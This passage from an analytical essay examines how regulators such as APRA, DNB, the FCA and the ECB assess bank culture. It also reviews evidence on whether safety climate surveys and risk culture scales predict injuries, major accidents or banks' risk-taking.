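APRA also wanted to know about firms that had not had a scandal, so after the inquiry it asked the boards of 36 banks, insurers and pension funds to assess themselves. *Financial sector rife with 'complacency' and poor culture* (Mitchell, 2019) reports that APRA found unclear accountability and poor management of non-financial risks across all three industries. APRA then designed a survey of employees.

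The 2021 pilot covered ten general insurers. Guerdon Associates' *APRA shares insights from its new risk culture survey* (2021) reports that APRA invited all 11,600 of the insurers' staff to take part, and that the average response rate was 62 per cent. APRA (2022) reports that by November 2022 it had surveyed 61 firms and sent the questionnaire to more than 230,000 people.

The questions cover ten dimensions of risk culture. MinterEllison's *APRA cautions banks against 'complacency' on risk* gives examples, including whether leaders challenge decisions appropriately, whether employees understand the emerging risks in their part of the business and whether they feel safe to speak up. For each dimension, APRA measures how far staff agree with the statements and compares the result with other firms' results. A firm can therefore score above average in an industry where every firm is careless.

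The levels of agreement are hard to interpret. In APRA's *No room for complacency on bank risk culture*, which covers 18 banks, staff at major and foreign banks agreed with the statements more than staff at regional and mutual banks did. APRA thought this probably reflected the larger banks' complexity and the maturity of their risk management. But the British mutuals that Ashby and colleagues described seemed to manage with little formal control. Australian mutuals may be different, or the survey may partly measure how much formal risk management a bank has. APRA's *Risk culture 10 dimensions* supports the second explanation, because it defines one dimension as clear responsibility "across the three lines of defence". An employee of a small mutual without three lines might honestly disagree with a statement about that dimension and still be very careful with the members' money.

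Differences within a firm are more informative. APRA found executives overconfident about how well their own banks managed risk. If directors think people feel safe to speak up but staff in one branch say they do not, the supervisor knows where to look next, whatever the national average is. APRA seems to use the survey in roughly this way. Ashurst's *Key insights from APRA's pilot risk culture survey* describes the results as a guide to what the regulator should assess and validate before it forms a definitive view.

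The survey could also show change over time, if APRA repeats it. Guerdon Associates' *APRA* (2022) criticised APRA for not comparing the bank results directly with those of a related 2018 survey, so readers could not easily tell whether anything had improved.

### Britain, the euro area and the United States

In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, planned a comparative study of culture to find out whether banks' culture-change programmes were "driving the right behaviour". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the FCA meant to look at how banks paid, appraised and promoted middle managers and how they handled concerns that staff reported. The FCA dropped the study that December.

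In reply to a request for information, the FCA objected to the word "shelved". It said that it had completed an initial phase, decided against a second, and thought it could do more by working with firms individually. Sharecast's *FCA scraps banking and insurance probes* quotes the MP Mark Garnier, who regretted the lost chance to see best and worst practice across all banks. Another MP, John Mann, called the decision a "surrender to big banks". The FCA denied that the Treasury had been involved, and its chairman told the Treasury Committee that there had been "nothing secret" about the decision. Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the committee, said that the FCA could have handled it better (Treasury Committee, 2016).

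Supervising banks one by one is defensible and close to what DNB does. But Garnier had a point, because if each bank hears only about itself, outsiders cannot learn whether the regulator treats banks consistently or which culture change programmes work.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, went further before it also drew back. DNB's method had already become part of the European supervisory system. In July 2024 the ECB published a draft guide on governance and risk culture, and promised a final guide after the consultation (ECB, 2024). According to Covington's *ECB publishes draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024), the ECB treated weaknesses in these areas as early warnings, or even root causes, of later trouble, and judged that banks' progress had "not generally been sufficient".

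In June 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it would replace the draft guide with a report "focused exclusively on good practices", planned for the first quarter of 2027. The decision came out of a review of about 130 supervisory publications. According to PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026), the ECB also confirmed that its publications create no obligations beyond the law, and that a bank's departure from a guide should not by itself bring a supervisory reaction. The ECB can still criticise a particular bank's governance, but it will have to base its criticism on the facts of that bank.

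American supervisors have moved in the same direction. In the 2010s the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was a leading advocate of reforming bank culture and held a series of conferences on it. In October 2025 two federal agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed to reserve formal criticism mainly for breaches of law and for practices likely to do material harm to a bank's finances. Under such a rule, an examiner who thought a board too docile would have to explain how this was likely to lose the bank money.

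### Objections to supervising culture

**Examiners tend to find the faults they look for.** DNB's examiners start with a hypothesis about what is wrong, usually at a firm that somebody already worries about, which helps explain why they often find something. They treated politeness as a risk on one board, and in 2023 DNB counted conflict and subgroups as a risk on others. Both judgements may be right, but examiners who can object to either politeness or conflict need checks on their judgement. DNB therefore requires several kinds of evidence and has outsiders challenge the findings. These checks should catch one examiner's hunch, but are less likely to catch a belief that all the supervisors share, such as that dominant chief executives are dangerous. To DNB's credit, its examiners do sometimes find little wrong, and one banker recalled being told that his bank's culture was "okay".

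This objection applies more strongly to the Commonwealth Bank panel, because its terms of reference assumed that something in the bank's governance, culture and accountability had contributed to the incidents. Firms that assessed themselves found similar weaknesses, which APRA might cite in the panel's defence, but their boards already had the panel's report and knew which faults a regulator would expect them to admit.

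**A firm cannot use evidence to appeal against a supervisor's judgement of its culture.** A bank can dispute its capital ratio by recalculating it, but it is less clear how it would dispute a finding that its chief executive is too dominant. An adviser to Dutch banks told Conley and his co-authors that no article of law forbids a dominant chief executive. DNB says it only looks for risks and does not classify cultures as good or bad. The adviser thought DNB plainly did have views about bad cultures, and the researchers agreed. DNB also writes that whether a situation has an objectively correct interpretation does not matter for understanding behaviour, which makes an appeal harder in principle.

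DNB can reply that it mostly persuades, so there is little to appeal against. Many bankers did not believe this, because they suspected that the findings influenced DNB's "fit and proper" tests, which decide who may serve as a director. DNB's staff denied any direct connection, though some admitted that concerns might reach the other supervisors informally. Conley and his co-authors call the suspicion a misperception, but one lawyer told them that far less would have changed without that suspicion. If the lawyer is right, some of the programme's influence comes from bankers' fear that its findings will count against them in the tests.

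The Commonwealth Bank faced heavier and more explicit consequences, but APRA published the panel's report, so shareholders, journalists and the bank itself could see the reasons. DNB keeps its reports on individual firms confidential to protect trust. Confidentiality is reasonable when the consequence is an uncomfortable conversation, but much less reasonable when a director could lose their career.

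**Some boards behave differently when examiners are watching.** One chief executive told the researchers that his directors acted "weird" under observation and settled their disagreements beforehand, in case DNB misread them. An adviser said some boards postponed sensitive topics until the examiners had gone. Other bankers thought people could not keep up an act for long. One said his colleagues forgot about the examiners within five minutes, and another recalled the examiners' view that a "real macho CEO" could behave well for only half an hour.

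DNB admits that one meeting proves little and uses it mainly to check what it has learned from documents and interviews. The documents offer some protection against staged behaviour, because directors cannot change minutes they approved a year earlier. The abandoned British review might have been even harder for banks to manipulate, since it would have covered promotions and the complaints staff had already made. It would also have addressed the criticism from several Dutch bankers that DNB looks too much at the top and too little at middle managers. Surveys look more vulnerable, because managers have a reason to coach their staff once they know that the regulator will compare their score with a rival's.

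**Supervisors lack the skills.** DNB hired psychologists to address this objection, and some bankers valued the result, with one calling the feedback "a present". Others worried that culture might become a hobby for psychologists, or thought the examiners too young. According to one member of the banking community, retired executives on bank boards found it awkward to have a 32-year-old checking whether they did their job well. Their discomfort is weak evidence about the examiners' competence, but an examiner whom directors do not take seriously will have trouble changing their minds. Staffing is a harder problem. FINSIA, a professional body in Australia, reported that a team of 13 experts had carried out about 100 Dutch assessments in eight years. At that rate a large country would need a great many psychologists, which makes a questionnaire attractive even to a regulator that would learn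 more from interviews.

**Supervisors usually become interested in culture only after a failure.** Several supervisors told Starling Insights, which publishes research on culture in finance, that agencies had typically stepped up such work in response to a crisis. APRA began its inquiry only after the Commonwealth Bank's troubles were public. Anyone who looks for complacency at a disgraced bank will probably find it, but may not think to look for it at an equally complacent bank that has been lucky.

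The best reply is to examine firms before anything goes wrong, as DNB does in its reviews of a single theme across several firms and APRA does with its survey. DNB says that behaviour has "a certain predictive quality" for financial performance. It could test this by comparing the colours it gave to boards with what later happened to those firms, including the firms it rated green. Confidentiality prevents outsiders from running this test, but DNB could run it internally and publish the totals.

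### What an examiner can see

Starting with a single decision is the strongest part of DNB's method, because a strategic decision leaves records from before anyone knew that examiners were coming. Suppose the chief risk officer objected to an acquisition in writing in March, and the April minutes record no discussion of the objection. The examiners don't need a theory of culture to ask each director separately what happened to it, and the bank can produce other documents if it thinks they have misunderstood.

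The same goes for escalations. When a bond trader breaks his limit, an examiner can establish when the risk officer found out, whom she told and how long it took someone with authority to act. With fifty such breaches, the examiner can check whether the profitable ones took longer to reach the directors than the loss-making ones.

An examiner can also find evidence of how an organisation responds to bad news in what happened to the problem and to the person who reported it. At one bank in DNB's 2023 review, risk management was officially a priority, but senior managers paid close attention to commercial successes and none to business that colleagues had blocked as too risky. Employees concluded that sales mattered more. An examiner could check part of that account against bonuses and promotions.

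Culture is harder to assess when nobody has recorded the bad news. At the engineer's company, there is no escalation to trace. An examiner might still find the failed run in the test machine's log and ask why nobody reported it, but would have to infer the shared assumption behind the silence from many such answers. Guldenmund's doubt about repeatability implies that a second examiner might infer a different assumption. A supervisor could test this by sending two teams separately to the same firm and comparing their reports.

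An examiner also cannot observe how people will behave under pressure they have not yet faced. A board that listens to its risk officer in a good year may stop listening when a rival starts to take its customers.

Steven Maijoor, who chairs supervision at DNB, appears to have reached a similar view. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, he says he is "a little bit careful" about focusing too much on culture, because what matters in the end is behaviour, and governance affects behaviour. A supervisor who took this approach might tell the trader's bank in a letter that its risk officers took nine days to report profitable breaches and two days to report losses. The letter would not need to mention culture, and the bank could check the dates.

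## Do safety climate surveys predict accidents?

Safety climate surveys predict workplace injuries only weakly, and there is little evidence that they predict disasters. Safety researchers have compared these surveys with injury records for decades, so their results are a good guide to how much a company can learn from a score. If this year's score is a poor predictor of next year's injuries, a company would be unwise to relax its formal controls because of a good score.

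### How researchers build and score a questionnaire

A safety climate questionnaire is a list of statements that employees rate by how much they agree, often on a scale from one to five. *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018) distinguishes two kinds. A universal questionnaire contains statements that suit any workplace, such as "Safety is given a high priority by management". An industry-specific one refers to particular hazards or pressures. A scale for truck drivers, for instance, includes "Company management cares more about on-time delivery than my safety". Agreement with that statement indicates a poor safety climate, so researchers reverse its score before averaging the answers.

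Researchers usually sort the statements into dimensions, such as management commitment, training and communication. They then check whether people who agree with one statement in a dimension tend to agree with the others. This check shows that the statements belong together, but not that the score is related to accidents.

*Determinants of Safety Climate in Industrial Settings* (Da Silva, Bornia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of safety climate questionnaires for industry. The questionnaires had between 7 and 81 statements and covered 3 to 11 dimensions. Every study reported internal consistency, but few tested whether scores were associated with safety outcomes. The reviewers rated 20 of the studies "inadequate" on a standard checklist for measurement research and only four "very good". The checklist is strict, since one missing procedure can put a study in the bottom category,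 and some of the older studies predate the standards. Still, a company that picks a published questionnaire cannot assume that anyone has tested whether its scores predict injuries.

Some statements in safety climate questionnaires do not measure safety climate. For *Safety Climate and Injuries*, a meta-analysis combining the results of many studies, Beus, Payne and colleagues had four raters check 29 questionnaires for statements that did not concern an organisation's safety policies, procedures or practices. The most common of these were about how dangerous the job was. A roofer who says his job is dangerous may be describing the work itself rather than how his employer manages safety. Dangerous jobs produce more injuries whatever the climate, so these statements make a questionnaire seem to track injuries better than it does.

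Climate is a shared perception, so researchers also have to decide when a group's answers are similar enough to average. One common index of agreement, written r<sub>wg</sub>, compares the spread of a group's answers with the spread that random answers would produce:

r<sub>wg</sub> = 1 − (variance of the group's answers ÷ variance of random answers)

On a five-point scale, random answers have a variance of 2. Suppose the five members of the engineer's test team answer 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 when asked whether their manager puts safety first. The average is 4 and the variance is 0.5, so the index is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. The sales team answers 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2. Their average is also 4, but the variance is 2, so the index is 0. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) accepted averaged answers as a group score if they met an agreed standard, such as an index of 0.70. The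 test team would meet that standard, but the sales team would not. The paper also accepted measures taken for the whole group at once, such as a supervisor's rating.

### Which came first, the score or the injury?

Only prospective studies test whether safety climate surveys predict accidents. In these studies, researchers survey employees and then count injuries over the following months. Retrospective studies count injuries from the year before the survey.

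Beus and colleagues argue that it matters a great deal whether a study measures climate before or after the injuries. Many researchers have ignored the order and used the retrospective design, which is easier because the injuries have already happened. But when a worker loses a finger, his coworkers learn something about how seriously the company takes safety, and they may give it lower scores in the next survey. A retrospective study would then find a correlation even if climate had no influence on injuries.

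The table below gives the main results. A negative correlation means that better scores went with fewer injuries, and zero means no connection. All three teams increased the size of their correlations to allow for unreliable questionnaires. The 95% intervals, which show the statistical uncertainty, are for the adjusted correlation in Christian and colleagues' paper and the unadjusted correlation in the other two.

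| Meta-analysis | What it compared with injuries | Correlations combined | Total sample | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Individuals' answers | 27 | 27,639 people | −0.14 | −0.17 to −0.11 |
| Christian and colleagues | Group scores | 13 | 421 groups | −0.39 | −0.48 to −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Group scores, injuries afterwards | 11 | 448 | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.07 |
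| Beus and colleagues | Group scores, injuries beforehand | 10 | 251 | −0.29 | −0.41 to −0.10 |
| Beus and colleagues | Individuals' answers, injuries beforehand | 32 | 16,011 | −0.16 | −0.19 to −0.11 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Individuals' answers | 47 | 29,003 people | −0.14 | −0.17 to −0.10 |

Group scores predict accidents better than individual answers, partly because averaging removes personal quirks, such as one employee's general dislike of managers. Another reason may be that a group has more injuries to count than one person, which makes any connection easier to detect. The −0.39 figure is the most encouraging in the table, but it combines studies with different designs, and only 12 of the 90 studies that Christian and colleagues collected followed people over time. Some samples were also tiny, such as one of eight Finnish sawmills and wood-processing plants.

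The relevant correlation for prediction is −0.24, from studies that measured a group's safety climate before counting its injuries. Beus and colleagues found a slightly stronger correlation, −0.29, when the injuries came first, and concluded that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries. However, they call the difference "very small", and the intervals around the two estimates overlap so much that the reverse could easily be true. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke (2006) did find the reverse, though it combined individual and group scores. The safest conclusion is that climate and injuries influence each other, so nobody can tell how much of the correlation in retrospective studies reflects climate predicting injuries.

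The predictive correlation also varies widely between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true figure could lie between −0.65 and 0.18, depending on the setting. The survey would therefore be a good guide in some workplaces but useless or slightly misleading in others. The correlation also weakened as researchers counted injuries over a longer period. The average period was only about nine months, and much can change after that, including the manager whom the employees were rating.

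Jiang and colleagues compared universal and industry-specific questionnaires. Their full analysis covered 120 samples and 81,213 people. Industry-specific questionnaires correlated more strongly with how safely people said they behaved (0.53 against 0.47). Universal ones correlated more strongly with accidents and injuries (−0.17 against −0.10), but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for industry risk and the timing of the survey. Universal questionnaires had a clear advantage for other mishaps, such as errors and near misses (−0.32 against −0.09).

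Their adjustment for timing is more informative than their main comparison. The correlation between safety climate and accidents was 0.13 closer to zero when the accidents came after the survey than when they came before it, and the average correlation before adjustment was only about −0.13. If most of the samples used past accidents, as nearly all the individual-level studies collected by Beus and colleagues did, one person's answers may have almost no predictive power. The evidence that group scores predict accidents is stronger.

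Researchers continue to publish surveys taken at a single point in time, although they could settle much of this by surveying many workplaces and then recording later accidents. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* (Min, Jang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed Korean workers once. *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries* (Shabani, Moen and colleagues, 2025) did the same with 321 production workers and 50 managers and supervisors at four Tanzanian sites. These studies add countries and industries to the evidence but don't show whether the safety climate or the injuries came first. *Enhancing hospital safety*, a study of hospital staff, acknowledges that researchers still need to establish whether safety climate causes better performance.

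### Other explanations for the correlation

Even a good prospective study cannot show that climate prevented injuries. A profitable factory may buy better machine guards, which prevent injuries and also convince employees that managers care about safety. A high climate score would then correctly predict fewer injuries, but the guards would be the cause. Beus and colleagues treat climate as what employees think of safety policies, procedures and practices, so a high score is partly a favourable review of the company's structure. Climate research is therefore a poor basis for claiming that culture could work without structure.

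The separate dimensions of safety climate also do not show whether culture or structure better predicts accidents. In the prospective studies that Beus and colleagues combined, employees' belief in management's commitment to safety was the most dependable predictor of fewer injuries, with a correlation of −0.30. Better opinions of safety procedures were weakly associated with more injuries (0.19), but this figure rests on four small studies and is compatible with no connection. At group level, by contrast, Christian and colleagues found that employees' views of safety policies and procedures correlated with accidents and injuries about as strongly (−0.38) as management commitment did (−0.36). Each of these two averages comes from only three studies, so both are weak evidence for favouring culture or structure.

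Christian and colleagues plausibly propose that a good safety climate improves what workers know about safety and how much they care about it, which changes their behaviour and so affects accidents. In individual-level studies, climate correlated at 0.49 with safe behaviour, and safe behaviour correlated at −0.31 with accidents. If climate worked only through behaviour, its expected correlation with accidents would be 0.49 × −0.31, or about −0.15. The actual figure was −0.14. This match gives the proposal some support, but the same correlations could arise if a factory's wealth improved its climate, behaviour and accident record.

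Employees' moods are probably not the main reason that safety climate scores correlate with injuries. Mood could inflate the correlation when the same person supplies both measures. An employee who has fallen out with his manager, for example, may give the company poor marks for safety and also remember more of his own injuries. In the individual-level studies that Christian and colleagues examined, employees supplied 92% of the outcome measures. Group scores nevertheless correlated more strongly with medical and official records (−0.42) than with injuries that employees reported (−0.21). Only two studies in that comparison used employees' reports, but the individual-level results show the same pattern.

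Under-reporting could hide a real connection between survey scores and accidents. Beus and colleagues cite an American government audit which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, because employees fear discipline or would lose a bonus for a clean record. If a frightened crew has ten injuries and reports two, while a more open crew has four and reports all of them, the frightened crew will appear twice as safe. If its members also give the company poor marks for safety, the survey will seem to have failed, even though the lower marks came from the crew with more injuries.

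Range restriction can also weaken a correlation. If researchers survey only well-run plants, the plants' scores and injury rates will vary little, so the questionnaire will seem to predict less than it would across an entire industry. The same happens when almost no one in the sample has had an accident.

### What a correlation of 0.2 means

A company could split 200 teams into the 100 with the higher climate scores and the 100 with the lower. If half of all the teams have at least one injury during the next year, a correlation of 0.2 between a low score and an injury means that 40 of the high-scoring teams will have one, compared with 60 of the low-scoring teams.

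A safety manager who can inspect only 100 teams could use survey scores to choose them. If she picks 100 low-scoring teams, 60 will be headed for an injury, compared with 40 if she picks 100 high-scoring teams. But if she stopped inspecting the high scorers because their culture was good, she would miss those 40 teams. And if she punished the managers of the 100 low-scoring teams, 40 of them would have run a team without any injuries.

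The same correlation implies a larger relative difference in risk when injuries are rare. If only 5% of teams have a serious injury in the year, a correlation of 0.2 implies that fewer than 1 in 100 high-scoring teams will have one, compared with about 9 in 100 low-scoring teams. Conversely, if low-scoring teams have a 3% chance of a serious injury and high-scoring teams have a 1% chance, the correlation is only about 0.07. Most readers of a journal article would pass over a correlation that small, although the low-scoring teams face three times the risk. A weak correlation with a rare event may therefore hide an important difference in risk, though it may be hard to collect enough data to establish it.

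### The blowout at Snorre Alpha

In 2003 researchers carried out a safety culture survey on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 28 November 2004 its operator, Statoil (now Equinor), lost control of a well. Gas surrounded the platform but did not ignite. Because the survey came first, this is a rare chance to compare survey results with what investigators found after a near-disaster.

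In *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) reconstruct what went wrong, partly from the official investigations. The crew was preparing to drill a new branch from an old well. An accident in 1995 had left holes in the well's steel casing, and the operator at the time had covered them with an inner pipe two and a half kilometres long. The crew would have to pull out part of this pipe, which would have been fairly safe under the original plan because a plug separated the well from the high-pressure gas below.

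On 2 November the planners decided to pierce the plug before removing the pipe. They had reasonable grounds, since piercing the plug would let them seal the bottom of the well permanently and leaving the pipe in place would help guide the piercing tool. But they did not work out the consequences of pulling the pipe from a well that was open to the gas. A meeting to discuss the risks was postponed to 19 November. The drilling rig finished its previous job two days early, work on the well began on the day set for the meeting, and the meeting never took place. When the crew pulled the pipe, the suction drew gas up the well and out through the old holes to the seabed.

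According to Wackers and Coeckelbergh, the leaders of the operations unit had made production the standard for everyone's work, and employees' critical remarks about control of the well were suppressed. Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak* reports that Statoil's own inquiry blamed poor planning, poor appreciation of the risk and failure to follow the company's governing documents. A later analysis for the regulator found weaknesses in "organisation, management, systems and work processes", according to Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005).

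The Norwegian safety researcher Stian Antonsen compared the survey with the investigations and found that the survey had given a far more favourable picture of the platform's culture. He concluded that surveys alone are a poor predictor of an organisation's safety.

The case deserves some caution because the investigators, like the Commonwealth Bank panel, already knew that something had gone badly wrong when they looked for faults. The culture may also have changed after the survey. In 2003 Statoil became the platform's second new operator in four years, and the drilling staff later moved to a new contractor. One failure also cannot show how often surveys fail. If a hundred platforms scored well on a questionnaire and one of them had a blowout, that could be quite a good record.

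The survey may also have covered the wrong people, because it took place on the platform while an operations unit on land ran the work on the well. The platform's crew did very well once the gas arrived. About 35 people stayed behind, restored the main power in breach of the safety rules and brought the well under control. Wackers and Coeckelbergh credit their skill, their trust in one another and their regular emergency exercises. High survey scores might therefore have been accurate for this crew without revealing the danger in the planning office.

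Interviews might have uncovered more. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012) describes an assessment of Norway's National Rail Administration in 2010, with a follow-up in 2011. The questionnaires and interviews gave different results, and Rolfsen proposes that questionnaires alone are not enough. He was a consultant at a firm that carried out such assessments, so he had some interest in recommending the more elaborate kind. The difference does not show which method is right, but it does show that a company relying on a questionnaire alone may get a different answer from the one its employees would give in conversation.

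### Personal injuries and major accidents

Almost all the research behind the correlations concerns personal injuries, such as falls, cuts and broken bones. Beus and colleagues suggest that minor injuries often precede serious ones. This is plausible when both have the same cause, as when people keep slipping on a staircase until somebody breaks a leg. It is much less plausible for an explosion, which may start with a faulty gauge that has never hurt anyone.

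An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed fifteen workers in March 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later concluded that BP had taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were also controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases. BP would have made the same mistake if it had relied on a climate survey that predicted only personal injuries, even if those predictions were perfect.

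Texas City also offers some support for surveys. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, consultants had surveyed and interviewed the refinery's staff only months earlier and reported an exceptional fear of catastrophic accidents. This warning, from people who worked with the equipment, was more useful than the injury rate. It did not prevent the explosion, because managers still have to act on a survey's findings by spending money or stopping production.

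Nuclear power stations are a good place to look for better evidence because they have taken safety culture seriously since Chernobyl. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) compared staff surveys from US nuclear plants with other measures of plant performance, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns, and found some correlations. These measures are more closely related to major accidents than minor injuries like sprained ankles are. But an unplanned shutdown usually means the safety system worked as intended, and no US commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979. The study therefore can't show that plants with better survey scores are less likely to have a meltdown, only that they run more smoothly.

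More careful surveys would not remove this difficulty, because major accidents are too rare. Suppose we know for certain which five of ten companies have strong cultures and which five have weak ones. Each strong company has a 1% chance of a major accident every year and each weak company a 3% chance, so a weak culture triples the risk. Over ten years, each group accumulates 50 company-years, and we would expect 0.5 accidents among the strong companies (50 × 0.01) and 1.5 among the weak ones (50 × 0.03).

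Accidents come in whole numbers, and with numbers this small luck dominates:

| After ten years | Probability |
|---|---|
| The weak companies have had more accidents | 62% |
| Both groups have had the same number | 26% |
| The strong companies have had more accidents | 12% |

The most likely tie is one in which no company has an accident, which happens about 13% of the time. A weak company might then conclude that its culture was fine. In the 12% of cases where the strong companies do worse, a newspaper could reasonably report that the companies with the best safety cultures had the most disasters.

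Researchers would need about 765 company-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would mean following about 77 strong and 77 weak companies for ten years, and few industries with catastrophic risks have that many companies. Real surveys would also put some companies in the wrong group, making the difference harder to detect. The cultures would have to stay the same for all ten years, but Beus and colleagues found that scores became less predictive over much shorter periods.

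Companies can avoid part of the problem by counting events that are more common than disasters and closer to the causes of disasters than personal injuries are. They could count overdue repairs to safety equipment, alarms that staff switched off and tests that failed without explanation. Each measure would need its own evidence that it precedes major accidents, but a company could collect enough cases to learn something within a year or two. At Snorre Alpha, the company could have counted how often work started before the meeting to discuss its risks.

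## In banks, do measures of culture predict risk-taking better than measures of structure?

Nobody has shown that measures of culture predict banks' risk-taking better than measures of structure. The best evidence comes from American banks, where those with stronger risk departments before the 2008 crisis had smaller losses during it. There is no comparable evidence for the leading survey of risk culture in banks, because its scores have mostly been compared with what the same employees report about their own behaviour at the same time. Researchers who infer culture from a bank's loans or records have found links with risk, but their measures may partly reflect structure.

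### The Macquarie risk culture scale

Elizabeth Sheedy, a finance scholar, and Barbara Griffin, a psychologist, developed the scale with colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney. It is a questionnaire about how much priority employees think their bank gives to managing risk, and it produces four scores:

- Avoidance is the belief that people ignore, play down or excuse risk issues and broken policies. One statement reads "senior leaders don't want to hear about bad news".
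- Valued is the belief that the bank genuinely respects risk management and the people who do it.
- Proactive is the belief that colleagues look for risks and deal with them early.
- Manager is the belief that one's immediate manager sets a good example.

*A Framework and Measure for Examining Risk Climate in Financial Institutions* (Sheedy, Griffin and Barbour, 2015) tested the questionnaire on 10,544 employees of three banks. The statements fell into the same four groups at each bank. As with safety questionnaires, this does not show that the scores predict anything.

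*Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions* (Sheedy and Griffin, 2014) makes the most direct comparison of culture with structure. It uses 10,730 responses from 113 business units at two Australian banks and one North American bank. Employees answered 22 questions about culture and rated their bank's structures, meaning its risk training, its policies and systems, its pay rules and its risk managers. They also described their own behaviour, both good (such as speaking up) and bad (such as bending rules to get a job done).

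Sheedy and Griffin then asked how much of the variation in behaviour each set of answers explained. They entered personal attributes first, such as seniority and appetite for risk, then structures, then culture.

| | Good behaviour | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Personal attributes | 10% | 7% |
| Added by structures | 13% | 21% |
| Added by culture | 6% | 13% |
| Total (rounded separately) | 28% | 42% |

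Structure seems to predict behaviour better than culture only because it was entered into the model first. Answers about the two overlap, and the overlap is counted towards whichever is entered first. When Sheedy and Griffin entered culture before structure, culture explained 16% of the variation in good behaviour and 33% of the variation in bad behaviour. If they still entered personal attributes first, structure can have added only about 2 percentage points to either total (subtracting personal attributes and then culture from the total gives 28 − 10 − 16 for good behaviour and 42 − 7 − 33 for bad).

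On those figures culture is by far the better predictor, but the comparison is unfair to structure. Sheedy and Griffin measured what employees thought of the structures, and people in the same bank work under the same chief risk officer and much the same policies. Most of the variation in their answers must therefore come from opinion or local experience. The culture questions also come close to measuring the behaviour they are supposed to explain. An employee who agrees that colleagues excuse broken policies is nearly reporting that people in his unit bend the rules. And an employee who is fed up with the bank may rate everything about it poorly, which is also a problem in workplace safety surveys.

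Sheedy and Griffin think structures work partly through culture, because good policies and training persuade people to take risk seriously, which changes how they behave. The overlap fits their account, but it fits the fed-up employee equally well. Hiring may matter too. *Risk management behaviour in banking*, which draws on some 36,000 survey responses from ten banks, links greater personal risk tolerance with less desirable behaviour, so a unit full of risk-tolerant people could look like a unit with a bad culture.

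In the 2014 data, employees who gave the bank high marks on Valued, one of the four scores, unexpectedly admitted to slightly more bad behaviour, once their other answers were taken into account. In *The Role of Risk Climate and Ethical Self-interest Climate*, Sheedy, Garcia and Jepsen (2020) tried the scale on 677 employees of three Australian pension funds and asked whether they would mislead people to help their employer. Valued on its own was unrelated to the answers. The researchers suspect that employees cannot easily tell the values their firm espouses from the ones it holds, a difficulty one would expect from Schein's three levels.

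Avoidance was the only one of the four associated with a willingness to mislead at all three funds. But it was no longer statistically significant at two of them once Sheedy and colleagues controlled for the simpler belief that people at work are mostly out for themselves. Sheedy may receive royalties from commercial use of the scale, so she deserves credit for publishing such a weak result.

None of this evidence tests prediction. Sheedy and Griffin (2018), in *Risk governance, structures, culture, and behavior*, surveyed seven large Australian and Canadian banks and acknowledged that they could not prove causation, because they had measured everything at the same time. They also pointed out that good risk management becomes evident only over decades, when it is too late to intervene. This is a fair argument for using a survey, but it also makes the survey hard to check. No published study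 appears to have tested the Macquarie scale against a bank's later losses or misconduct. The banks that took part in 2014 could run such a test themselves, unit by unit, using their losses and dismissals over the twelve years since.

Surveys taken after a scandal cannot show whether culture predicts risk-taking. UNSW BusinessThink's *Culture eats compliance for breakfast* describes a review at the Australian bank ANZ, for which consultants surveyed 3,495 employees. Only 43% of staff in the bank's Australian markets business believed that senior leaders' actions matched their words. By then, staff had complained repeatedly about certain colleagues and the leaders of that business had not acted decisively, so the low score could easily be a result of the trouble.

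The scale has one advantage over measures of a whole bank, such as the pay of its chief risk officer, because it can show differences between units. In the 2014 data, the share of staff with a favourable view on Avoidance ranged from 28% in the worst unit to 90% in the best. If these differences are related to losses, a bank could use the survey to identify which desks to worry about.

### An index of risk departments

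In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) measured structure from outside the banks. For the 2010 version of the paper, they collected information by hand on how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies organised their risk departments, and combined it into a Risk Management Index. Sheedy and Griffin describe the index as covering the board's risk committee and the standing of the chief risk officer. A bank scores higher if that officer sits on the top executive committee and is highly paid relative to the other executives.

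Banks with a higher index before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, better profits and share returns, and less tail risk (exposure to rare but extreme losses). Unlike the evidence for the Macquarie scale, this evidence uses information about structure from before the losses, and it measures the losses from accounts and share prices instead of employees' opinions.

Culture might explain both why a bank has a strong risk department and why it takes less risk. A cautious bank might appoint a powerful chief risk officer and also turn down bad mortgages, and it might have turned them down without the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in caution between banks. On average, banks ran less risk in the years when their risk departments were stronger. The 2010 version of the paper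 covers 2000 to 2008 and also adjusts for the possibility that a bank's risk affects its controls as well as the reverse. The later version covers 1995 to 2010 and relates risk to the index from an earlier period.

So a fixed culture cannot be the whole explanation, though a change in culture still could be. After a bad scare, the directors might add the risk officer to the top management team and, in the same month, tell the traders to take less risk.

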